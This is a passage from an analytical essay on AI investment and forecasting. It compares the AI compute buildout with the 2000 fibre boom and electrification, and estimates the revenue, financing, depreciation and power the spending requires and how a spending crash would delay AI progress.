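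A surplus of AI computing capacity would therefore be ambiguous evidence about timelines. It could mean that customers had found AI less useful than companies expected, which would suggest a later date for transformative AI. Or it could mean that researchers had found a way to do the same work with far fewer chips, in which case labs could use the spare capacity for experiments and progress might speed up. To tell the two apart, a forecaster needs to know whether the amount of work customers buy is still growing.

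### Signs of scarcity then and now

A fibre forecaster in 2000 could have pointed to a severe shortage. Silverman and Huntsberger report that manufacturers were taking 16 months to deliver fibre and expected the shortage to last at least until 2002. But the long wait showed only that many companies were building networks. The price of what those networks sold was already falling, by 20–30% a year in 1999 and early 2000 and by 40–60% on the most competitive routes. (TeleGeography's figures for major cities show even steeper falls.)

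AI companies also face long waits for equipment, especially memory, but the price of their capacity has been rising. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ*, reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% on 1 October. Rents for the H100 and H200 rose in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H100 dates from 2022, and customers would abandon chips that old first if there were a surplus. These price rises, late deliveries at Microsoft and Anthropic's purchases of expensive short-term compute are together good evidence that AI computing was still scarce in late 2026.

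Rental prices are an imperfect measure of surplus computing power. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October one index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. That median came from only 36 listings. The price of compute also normally falls by around 30% a year as chips improve, so falling prices would not prove a surplus. A forecaster in 1999 could have explained the fall in bandwidth prices in the same way. A fall much faster than 30% a year, affecting both newer and older chips, would be a stronger warning.

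Current prices are also a poor guide to capacity still under construction. In August 2000 TeleGeography expected undersea capacity to grow 40-fold in three years but still suggested that fears of a glut might be misguided, according to Lightwave's *Fear of fiber-optic glut may be misguided* (2000). Traffic that doubled every year would have grown only eightfold in that time. The equivalent check for AI compares growth in planned data-centre capacity with growth in paid use, after allowing for how much more work each chip will do.

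Even after the crash, fibre capacity could look scarcer than it was. eWeek's *Study* reported that in 2001 the consulting firm TeleChoice called the glut largely a myth, because 63% of the routes it studied between large US cities were at or near capacity. TeleChoice presumably counted only lit capacity, meaning fibre already equipped to carry traffic, and companies could add much more by installing equipment on strands they already had. AI companies cannot relieve a shortage as cheaply, because they have to buy the chips, but a lab that finds a more efficient way to run its models can relieve one almost as quickly.

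### Who pays, and for how long

The largest AI builders are much richer than the fibre companies were, so they could absorb the kind of losses that bankrupted companies such as Global Crossing, although Transformer notes that borrowing is growing. Their wealth makes a sudden collapse less likely, but it also lets them keep building even if demand falls short of expectations.

A surplus of chips would also shrink faster than a surplus of fibre. Unused fibre was still there when demand arrived, whereas chips lose most of their value within a few years. If construction stopped, the surplus would soon shrink as owners retired old chips, but they would have much less left to sell when customers returned.

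The most important difference is that forecasters can measure what customers pay for AI. During the fibre boom they relied on claims about traffic, and even accurate traffic figures would have been a poor guide to revenue. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that US internet connections brought in less than $25 billion in 2000, out of about $300 billion for the whole telephone industry. Anthropic earns more from customers than it spends on compute, according to its accounts, but OpenAI will probably spend more on compute in 2026 than it earns.

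The fibre boom began with the mistaken assumption that two exceptional years of growth would continue indefinitely. A forecaster with accurate revenue figures can still make the same mistake. The leading labs' revenue would rise 64-fold over three years if it quadrupled each year, but only eightfold if it doubled each year. If revenue per chip stayed the same, data centres planned for the faster rate would have eight times the capacity that customers needed at the slower one.

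## Allowing for the delay between investment and economic change

Capable AI would arrive before it transformed the economy, because companies need time to reorganise around a new technology. If an AI that could do most office work appeared in 2028, output would rise only as companies connected it to their records, decided who was responsible for its mistakes and moved staff to other jobs. This delay matters little when forecasting the Automated Coder, because only one company needs to use it, but it could add anything from a few years to several decades to a forecast of transformative AI.

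### Why new technologies need further investment

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out a theory of general-purpose technologies. These are technologies, such as steam power and electricity, that most industries use, that keep improving and that prompt further inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that such a technology creates opportunities, but its users must work out how to exploit them. For example, a better AI model gives a software company more reason to build a tool for checking hospital records, and demand for such tools gives the AI company more reason to improve the model. Neither company receives the full benefit of its own investment, so both may invest too little or wait for the other to move first.

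Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg turned this idea into a model of economic growth in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*. In their model, each new technology starts a cycle. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall at first, while companies invest in whatever the technology needs to be useful. Growth speeds up only once enough of those investments are in place.

AI appears to meet all three criteria for a general-purpose technology, according to Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve economists. But the label is little help in predicting the size or timing of the effect. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, complain that lists of such technologies have grown to include lasers and flexible manufacturing, and doubt that history has been long enough for so many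 revolutions.

### Forty years of factory electrification

The best-known example of the delay is electricity, which the economic historian Paul David described in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that electricity had once been just as disappointing.

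Thomas Edison began selling electricity from central power stations in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. In the factories of the time, one steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts.

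Manufacturers first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills, one large motor could drive more than a thousand looms. The switch could not save much, because driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs. In the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20–25% and let one department run while another was shut.

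The largest gains came when manufacturers put a motor on every machine. This required five to seven times as much motor capacity and usually cost more to install. But it let managers arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and build lighter, single-storey factories. Manufacturers who used electric drive often reported 20–30% more output from the same workers, machines and floor space.

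The table combines Devine's figures for US manufacturing with David and Wright's estimate of electricity's share in 1919.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by 1.2% a year between 1899 and 1919, then by 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital fell for 40 years, then rose by half in a decade. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Capital became more productive where electrification had gone further.

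David and Wright attribute the slow start mainly to old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after 1914, when regional utilities expanded. They attribute the surge only partly to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade before, so employers had a strong reason to use workers more efficiently.

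A forecaster who uses electrification as a precedent has to choose the date from which to measure the delay. It was about 40 years from the first power stations, but less than ten from when electricity became cheap. The precedent also suggests that a technology can transform manufacturing without bringing growth anywhere near the 30% a year that some economists use to define transformative AI. Total factor productivity in the whole private economy rose by about 22% in the 1920s, or 2% a year.

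### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may be a measurement error. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that companies adopting a general-purpose technology spend heavily on retraining, new procedures and custom software. Accountants and statisticians record this spending but miss much of the asset it creates. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies build the asset and too high once they use it.

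Suppose a company's 100 workers make goods worth $10 million a year. It moves some of them to redesigning its work around AI. Each of these workers makes $100,000 less in goods and creates $100,000 of know-how instead. The know-how then earns 20% a year and does not wear out.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Know-how at start of year | Measured output | Measured productivity compared with year 0 |
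|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | $10.0 million | – |
| 1 | 10 | $0 | $9.0 million | −10% |
| 2 | 10 | $1.0 million | $9.2 million | −8% |
| 3 | 5 | $2.0 million | $9.9 million | −1% |
| 4 | 0 | $2.5 million | $10.5 million | +5% |

True productivity never changes in this example. In year 1 the company produces $9 million of goods and $1 million of know-how, the same total as before. In year 4 it produces more because it is using an extra $2.5 million of unrecorded capital. Someone who saw only the official figures would think that AI had failed in year 1 and that productivity was growing by 6–8% a year in years 3 and 4.

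For a whole economy, the error in productivity growth is approximately:

*growth missed = unmeasured investment per measured dollar × measured investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of capital)*

The J-curve could hide an ordinary productivity boom, but not explosive growth. If AI investment is 2% of GDP, companies invest one unmeasured dollar for each measured one, investment grows by 50% a year and the capital stock grows by 30%, then measured growth is 0.4 percentage points too low (1 × 0.02 × (0.50 − 0.30)). The ratio of unmeasured to measured investment could be much higher. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that investors valued each dollar of computer capital at up to $11.80, which implies $10.80 of unmeasured assets. Even at that ratio, measured growth would be only about four points too low.

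The measured effect of earlier computing was smaller still. After adjusting for unmeasured assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put US productivity 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so official statistics understated annual productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points over that period. They inferred the unmeasured assets from companies' share prices, so their estimates would be too high if investors had overvalued the companies or were paying for monopoly profits. That makes the method hard to apply during an AI investment boom.

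The J-curve can also be used to excuse poor results, because a technology that never raises productivity produces the same early dip. Better evidence comes from following companies after they adopt AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data from 2025 in which industrial companies that adopted AI suffered disruption at first, and most then improved. Those companies mostly used older kinds of AI, so they are only a rough guide to how long today's models will take to raise productivity.

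### Perez's installation and deployment

Carlota Perez's 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* treats the investment boom as part of the delay. In her account, each technological revolution begins with an installation period of roughly 20 to 30 years, in which investors fund new infrastructure and companies with increasing recklessness. After a crash, governments and businesses change their rules and habits, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy during a deployment period of similar length. The railway crash of the 1840s and the telecom crash of 2000 fit this sequence.

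If Perez is right, a crash in AI investment would be a normal stage before economic change, and spending would peak decades before the largest benefits. But she bases the sequence on only five revolutions since the 1770s, and she chose their dates with hindsight. Simon Kuznets made a similar objection in 1940 to Joseph Schumpeter's theory that innovations come in long waves. Electrification also fits the sequence poorly, because Perez dates the age of steel and electricity from 1875, yet factories made their largest gains from electricity in the 1920s. By her dating, the next revolution, of oil, cars and mass production, was already being installed by then.

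Perez's sequence of installation followed by deployment gives no clear date for AI. She considers AI part of the computing revolution that began in 1971, in which case installation ended long ago. If AI is instead a new revolution that began in the 2010s, deployment might not start until the 2030s or 2040s.

### Will AI spread faster than electricity?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products across the economy. They argue that faster progress in methods does little to speed up adoption, which depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws change. Companies also learn to use AI safely mainly by using it, which takes longer in fields such as medicine, where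 mistakes can cause serious harm.

The opposing argument is that AI can do much of the complementary work itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and train the staff. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) describes AI as able to take part in preparing, carrying out, monitoring and checking economic work, whereas earlier technologies only made such work more productive. New companies could also organize around AI from the start, without waiting to replace old facilities.

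The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the delay consists of work that AI could do. Suppose reorganising an industry takes ten years, with six spent designing systems, writing software and training people, and four spent on approvals, construction and persuading customers. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the total falls to 4.6 years, and it can't fall below four however fast AI becomes. Someone who thinks AI could speed up nine of the ten years by the same factor would expect the whole change to take less than two years.

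The delay may be shortest in software, where testing is cheap and few changes need a regulator's permission. Research may also change quickly. Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding it up, and cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, and the use of AI to predict protein structures. But discoveries can still take time to affect the economy, because new drugs need clinical trials and new materials need factories.

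### Adoption and productivity in 2025 and 2026

In an analysis mostly completed in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues found that American consumers and companies were adopting AI rapidly, although most companies used it little or not at all. Its effect on national productivity appeared small. Productivity growth had risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predated generative AI. The researchers still expect large and lasting effects, and note that ChatGPT had been available for only three and a half years.

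Surveys differ even on whether AI use at work is rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* compare several surveys of American workers. In two of them, including Gallup's, the share who use generative AI at work is still rising towards 50%, while in a third it has fallen. In an international comparison, American companies reported the highest adoption but expected to use AI only slightly more in future. That expectation supports Narayanan and Kapoor, if companies are good at predicting their own behaviour.

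Studies of particular jobs find clearer benefits. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer-support staff more productive, especially the less experienced ones. The paper warns against reading too much into such results, because people in jobs that AI could affect may not use it, and companies that use it may not become more productive.

This evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides would expect light use and small national effects this early. The slow-diffusion view would be much less plausible if companies that had used AI heavily for two or three years began to outperform their competitors by a wide margin, or if start-ups with very few employees began to take over established industries.

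### Nordhaus's tests and the Stanford tracker

In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as the point at which improvements in computing and AI cause growth to rise rapidly and keep rising. He proposed six signs that would indicate it was approaching and concluded that it was "not near".

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker uses three of these tests: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital, and a rising share of computing and software in the capital stock. The Lab dropped two others, how easily capital can replace labour and how much productivity growth the national accounts miss, because both are hard to measure regularly.

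The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of whether capital is growing faster than output, because the ratio of capital to output could rise or fall. Companies might build a lot of capital before it produces much, then get far more output from each unit. American factories followed this pattern during electrification. Capital grew faster than output until 1919, but output grew faster in the 1920s, so the test would have given the wrong result just as the gains arrived.

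The lab then added measures of output, interest rates, energy and supply chains to make 12 indicators. On 1 July 2026 it rated them as follows:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; computing and similar equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
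| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share of the cost of electronics, and the highest such share in any industry |

The last two indicators trace each dollar of cost through all of an industry's suppliers. If the whole dollar went to the owners of machines rather than to workers, machines could in effect make more machines without human labour. Neither indicator was rising.

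To rate an indicator, the lab estimates its normal behaviour from data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates thousands of possible later paths around the 2010 level and compares them with the actual figures. A reading higher than 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, one between 80% and 95% as mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20% as evidence against.

Six of the 12 indicators rate as mild or strong, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance alone. This excess is weak evidence about AI, partly because several indicators overlap. The simulations also hold each trend flat after 2010, so an indicator that has kept rising since before the AI boom can be rated strong, as both of the strong ones were. The lab's later overview, which includes some data from July, still finds no decisive evidence of transformation.

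### What should move before GDP

Investment should change first, followed by what AI can do for a given price, then how much people use it, and finally productivity. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by the White House's economic advisers, gives a similar order and warns that total factor productivity is a lagging indicator. It attributes many of the productivity gains of the 1990s to technology that companies bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

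Building data centres counts as output, so GDP can rise before anyone uses them. The White House calculates that AI investment added 1.3% to GDP at an annual rate in the first half of 2025, and suggests that this rules out the lowest estimates of AI's effect, such as Acemoglu's 0.9–1.6% over ten years. The investment figure doesn't rule out Acemoglu's estimate, which covers the gains from using AI rather than the spending on building it.

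Electricity generation and the share of computing equipment in business assets are also early signs, but they mostly confirm that companies are building. Interest rates could move even earlier because investors look ahead, but their reactions to AI news have been hard to interpret.

The most useful indicators track changes that happen after investment but before GDP growth. Electric motors supplied a quarter of factory power in 1909, ten years before productivity rose sharply, so a forecaster who counted motors would have expected the gains too soon. Counting the factories that had rearranged their machines would have been more informative. The equivalent for AI is the share of companies that have redesigned jobs or whole departments around it. Surveys that record only whether a company uses AI do not measure this.

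Productivity and hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI should also change before national figures do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that since ChatGPT's launch, employment in these occupations has fallen noticeably among workers aged 22 to 25, while it has grown for people of the same age in less exposed occupations. The difference fades among older workers. This pattern may instead reflect employers having hired too many young programmers before 2022. It would be stronger evidence of an approaching transformation if output per worker in the exposed occupations were also rising quickly and the decline spread to experienced staff.

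## Judging whether the spending can continue

AI may take years to raise productivity, so companies need enough money to keep building in the meantime. A forecaster can test an investment projection by calculating how much revenue it requires, then checking whether companies can fund the spending until that revenue arrives and whether suppliers can deliver the equipment.

### How much revenue the equipment needs

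At the 25% depreciation and 15% return assumed earlier, companies that own $1 trillion of equipment must earn $400 billion a year from it before depreciation. Customers also have to cover electricity, staff and other running costs. If those take half of revenue, leaving a 50% margin, the companies need $800 billion in sales:

*required revenue = value of equipment × (depreciation rate + required return) / margin*

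| Equipment lasts | Yearly depreciation | Earnings needed, $ billions | Revenue needed at a 50% margin, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | 483 | 967 |
| 4 years | 25% | 400 | 800 |
| 5 years | 20% | 350 | 700 |
| 6 years | 17% | 317 | 633 |

If higher interest rates led investors to require a return of 18% instead of 15%, the four-year figure would rise only to $860 billion, because depreciation makes up most of the cost of short-lived equipment. The margin has a much larger effect. With a margin of 25%, the companies would need $1.6 trillion.

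The $800 billion a year supports a stock of equipment worth $1 trillion. If the companies spent $1 trillion on equipment every year, the stock would grow until depreciation matched new purchases, at $4 trillion, and they would need $3.2 trillion a year to support it.

Buildings and power equipment, about a third of the cost, last longer than chips, which lowers the revenue required. If they last 20 years, average depreciation falls to 18%, and each $1 trillion of equipment and buildings requires $667 billion of revenue a year. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects US investment of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. If that investment were spread evenly, the equipment and buildings would be worth about $5.6 trillion at the end of 2032 and would require revenue of roughly $3.8 trillion a year. A later version of the paper lowers the projection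 to nearly $9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026).

### Why published estimates differ

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, popularised a simpler calculation in *AI's $600B Question*. He doubles Nvidia's annual revenue to include the other costs of a data centre, then doubles it again so that the companies using the chips can earn a 50% gross margin. Nvidia sales of $150 billion therefore require $600 billion in revenue from those companies' customers. In July 2026 StrictlyVC reported his updated estimate that $1.5 trillion of infrastructure spending in 2026 requires $3 trillion in revenue.

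Cahn's figure is the total revenue that one year's spending must eventually bring in, and it includes no return for investors. Spread over a five-year life, $3 trillion is $600 billion a year. A 15% return would raise the requirement to about $1.05 trillion a year.

Bernstein and Cummings estimate in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026) that hyperscalers need $13–18 trillion in revenue over ten years. They cite an Economist journalist's comparison of several independent estimates, which put the requirement at $2.4–3.0 trillion a year by 2030. On generous assumptions, that is five or six times what the companies earn from AI now, so their AI revenue would have to grow by 50–57% a year. Peck writes in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (2026) that revenue must triple or quadruple every year for a decade. This cannot be right, because tripling ten times would multiply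 revenue 59,000-fold.

According to Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031*, the consulting firm Bain puts the required revenue much higher, at $6 trillion a year by 2031, and existing uses of AI could supply $1.2–1.8 trillion of it. That leaves a gap of more than $4 trillion. A year earlier, Bain had expected a gap of about $800 billion in 2030, as Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) note in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*. Required revenue rises when companies plan to build more, so a larger gap may reflect bigger plans rather than weaker demand, and companies can also close it by building less.

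These targets are demanding but not absurd. If the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic doubled every year from its October 2026 level, it would reach about $2.7 trillion at the end of 2030, although hyperscalers would receive only part of that. The targets are also far below the $20 trillion that Erdil associates with automating all remote work, so the buildout could pay for itself without producing transformative AI.

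Peck reports that six hyperscalers have spent nearly $1 trillion more since 2024 than they have earned from AI. Much of that money bought equipment that will keep generating revenue for years, so even a successful buildout would have a large gap between spending and earnings at this stage.

### How long chips last

Critics accuse technology companies of exaggerating how long their chips last. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues for a life of one to three years, while companies assume five or six in their accounts. On $100 billion of chips, depreciation is about $17 billion a year over six years, compared with $33 billion a year over three. Assuming six years instead of three therefore raises reported profit by about $17 billion in each of the first three years, without bringing in any extra cash. Amazon depreciates its servers over five years, the shortest period used by any large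 cloud provider, according to SemiAnalysis.

Part of the dispute arises because a chip's "life" can mean how long it earns a good return or how long it stays in service. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* uses rental prices to estimate what a chip earns each year, and finds good returns for three years. In the fourth, rent no longer covers the chip's full cost, including the return on the money invested. It still covers electricity and other running costs, so the owner keeps the chip in service. A forecaster should use the shorter life to judge whether the investment pays and the longer one to estimate how much computing power is available.

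So far old chips have held their value better than the critics expected. In 2024 Cahn predicted that H100s would depreciate quickly once Nvidia released the B100, which he said would perform 2.5 times as well for 25% more money. If buyers cared only about performance per dollar, an H100 would have lost half its value. Yet H100 rents were rising in late November 2026, four years after the chip's release. That is evidence that chips stay useful for more than three years, but the shortage of computing power is helping sustain demand for old ones. Their rents could fall quickly if supply caught up.

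### Who pays in the meantime

Until recently, the largest companies could pay for construction from operating cash flow, the money their businesses generate before capex. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the combined capex of five hyperscalers will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) adds SpaceX and forecasts that all six companies will spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

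S&P Global Ratings generally assumes a turning point in 2028, when revenue grows faster and capital spending grows more slowly. This assumption is weak evidence that the spending will pay off. If the revenue comes later, companies will have to borrow for longer or cut construction.

US hyperscalers have already begun to borrow heavily. They issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025, according to FI Desk's *Ratings & Analysis*. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, expects a growing role for private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). It rates the risk to financial stability as moderate, but says the boom depends on AI companies meeting high expectations for earnings.

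Some of the debt does not appear on the technology companies' balance sheets. For its Hyperion data centre, Meta kept a 20% stake in a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. 许 reports in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%* that the venture's financing company borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion. If the expected cash flow fell by 10% and the assets lost value in proportion, the owners' $3 billion of equity would be gone. Meta rents the site under five consecutive four-year leases. If it leaves early, it may owe the lenders money under a guarantee of the building's value.

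A four-year lease is weaker evidence of long-term confidence than building a data centre outright, and it is easy to miss. In early 2026 hyperscalers had signed about $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun, according to a Moody's estimate cited in anomalyinvestments' *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to say whether off-balance-sheet financing threatens the financial system, but warns that it is hard to trace who would bear the losses.

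### How Anthropic borrowed against future revenue

Labs have much less cash than hyperscalers, so their ability to borrow is a harder test of whether funding can continue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt financing Anthropic's expansion. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before the company's revenue surged.

About $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt, and if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the chips. Broadcom, which profits when customers install more TPUs, guarantees most of the loan:

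| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Lenders accepted some direct exposure to Anthropic, but demanded 2.75 percentage points more interest than on the A2 debt. Part of that difference compensates them for being repaid last, so the guarantee is worth less than 2.75 points. Five related data-centre projects borrowed another $15.2 billion, and Google promised to cover part of the losses if their tenant, the cloud company Fluidstack, stopped paying rent.

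Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier labs' compute. This is convincing for the next year or two, because lenders were willing to fund Anthropic when it was much smaller. It is less clear that the arrangement can grow as planned. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would cost up to $700 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as in that deal, its exposure would be about $600 billion before repayments. Lenders would presumably trust each new guarantee less as the total grew.

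Smaller companies may already find it harder to raise money. The Information, reporting on a panel with executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, describes capital as the main bottleneck. Both accounts could be right, since those companies lack Anthropic's revenue.

### Suppliers and commitments

Suppliers also invest directly in their customers. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which reminded analysts of the telecom suppliers that had lent customers money to buy their equipment (Tunguz, 2025). If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia's sales rise by $10 billion although no user of AI has paid for anything. Those sales are therefore evidence of Nvidia's confidence rather than of demand for AI.

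Bernstein and Cummings point out that such investments also spread losses. If a lab lost customers to cheaper open models, a hyperscaler that had invested in it would lose both rent and the value of its stake.

Labs often have to order capacity before they know how much customers will want, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes. Anthropic has committed to spend an average of roughly $106 billion a year through 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure. To keep that share, it would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year, a little over twice its October run rate. At recent growth rates, it would pass that level in 2027 or 2028. If growth stopped now, the average annual commitment would exceed its annual revenue.

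Bernstein and Cummings calculate that in 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 and OpenAI $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, more than twice Uber's rate in 2016. These figures are partly out of date, because Anthropic's revenue has since risen much faster than its compute costs. OpenAI still depends more than Anthropic on outside investors, so it would be in greater danger if they withdrew.

Late in 2026, investors were still willing to fund the buildout, but interest rates were rising. Rates affect heavily indebted projects more than the required-revenue formula implies. Hyperion's expected income is about 1.15 times its debt payments, so a 13% drop could leave too little to cover them. According to iStart, S&P had earlier warned of "a rocky 2027" if AI earned too little and lenders became more cautious.

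### Power, chips and construction time

Money cannot buy computing power faster than suppliers can deliver it. Beyond that point, extra spending only raises prices.

Electricity may be the hardest input to expand. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection includes 183 GW of new US data centres by 2032. He estimates that a 200 MW site uses as much electricity as 170,000 homes. At that rate, the new data centres would use the same amount as 155 million homes, more than the country has. The projection averages 23 GW of new data centres a year, compared with the 18 GW that Bernstein expects in 2026. Partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz expect new data centres to need about 44 GW more power before 2028 and the grid to add only about 25 GW, as 董 reports in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建*.

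Companies cannot simply move the chips into older data centres. A traditional rack of servers draws 5–10 kilowatts, while a current AI rack can draw well over 100 and often needs liquid cooling. The Andreessen Horowitz partners also say that key components are booked until 2028 and that memory makers have three years of orders. They were launching a fund to invest in AI infrastructure, so they had reason to emphasise shortages, but rising prices for memory and chip rental support their claims.

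Chipmakers may also choose not to expand. An October 2025 analysis cited by Sequoia Capital found that revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had grown by 50% since 2022, while its capital spending had grown by only 10%. TSMC has to pay for factories that will operate for many years, so its caution was a sign that at least one important supplier doubted the boom would last.

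An AI data centre takes about two years to build on average. Cahn expected delays to define 2026, and Microsoft received some capacity late, but total spending still grew enormously. He suggested watching whether hyperscalers store new chips in warehouses because their data centres are not ready. If they did, reported capex would rise before usable computing power did.

For the next year or two, these physical limits are probably tighter than the financial ones, at least for the largest companies. For each year, a forecaster should estimate how much capacity companies can pay for and how much suppliers can deliver, then use the lower figure.

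### What a crash would do to AI progress

A crash would leave the existing chips running. At 25% yearly depreciation, equipment keeps 42% of its value after three years without replacement (0.75³ = 0.42). Its computing power would fall much less, because a working three-year-old chip does as many calculations as it did when new. The chip loses value mainly because newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

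The effect of a spending crash on forecast AI dates depends on how much it slows the growth of computing power. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled in a year, from 33 units to 100, so that year's spending bought 67 units. Annual spending then drops to half that level for two years, while a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year as the year before. This spending adds 45 units in the first year and 61 in the second, bringing the stock to 206 instead of the 900 it would have reached by continuing to triple. At the old pace, the stock would have reached 206 in about eight months, so the crash delays compute growth by about 16 months.

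The delay to AI progress is shorter if algorithms keep improving at their usual rate. In the earlier example, spending and cheaper compute together accounted for 44% of progress, so the delay falls from 16 months to seven.

| Spending during the two years | Compute at the end (start = 100) | Delay if algorithms are unaffected | Delay if algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows fast enough to keep tripling compute | 900 | None | None |
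| Stays flat | 312 | 5 months | 12 months |
| Falls by half | 206 | 7 months | 16 months |
| Stops | 100 | 11 months | 24 months |

The calculation ignores chip failures and assumes that growth returns to normal afterwards. It also assumes that the leading labs' compute grows in line with the world's. That may be too pessimistic, because surviving labs could cheaply rent some of the compute that now serves other users. Doubling its share of the world's compute would give a lab the equivalent of about six months of growth at its usual fourfold yearly rate.

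Cahn expects a bust to hurt mainly investors, while start-ups benefit from cheap computing power. That is plausible for companies that build products on existing models. Labs that need new funding for each generation of models would be in more danger. Google can fund its lab from advertising profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business. A lab that lost its funding could protect its revenue by moving chips from research to paying customers, but this would slow its progress. Sales would therefore be a poor measure of the damage from the bust.

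A longer slowdown would have larger effects. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those projections, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive four years later than if compute kept growing at its historical rate. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later.

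Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the pace halves, a milestone that was one year away arrives one year late, while one that was five years away arrives five years late.

To check the assumed link between compute and time horizons, Whitfill and his co-authors compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family used nearly the same methods, so most of the difference came from compute. Time horizons rose about 2.8-fold for each tenfold increase in training compute, and one common slope fitted both families well. The gains seemed to shrink slightly for the largest models. Including this shrinkage lengthens the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven, so the results depend heavily on whether it is real, and two families are too few to establish that.

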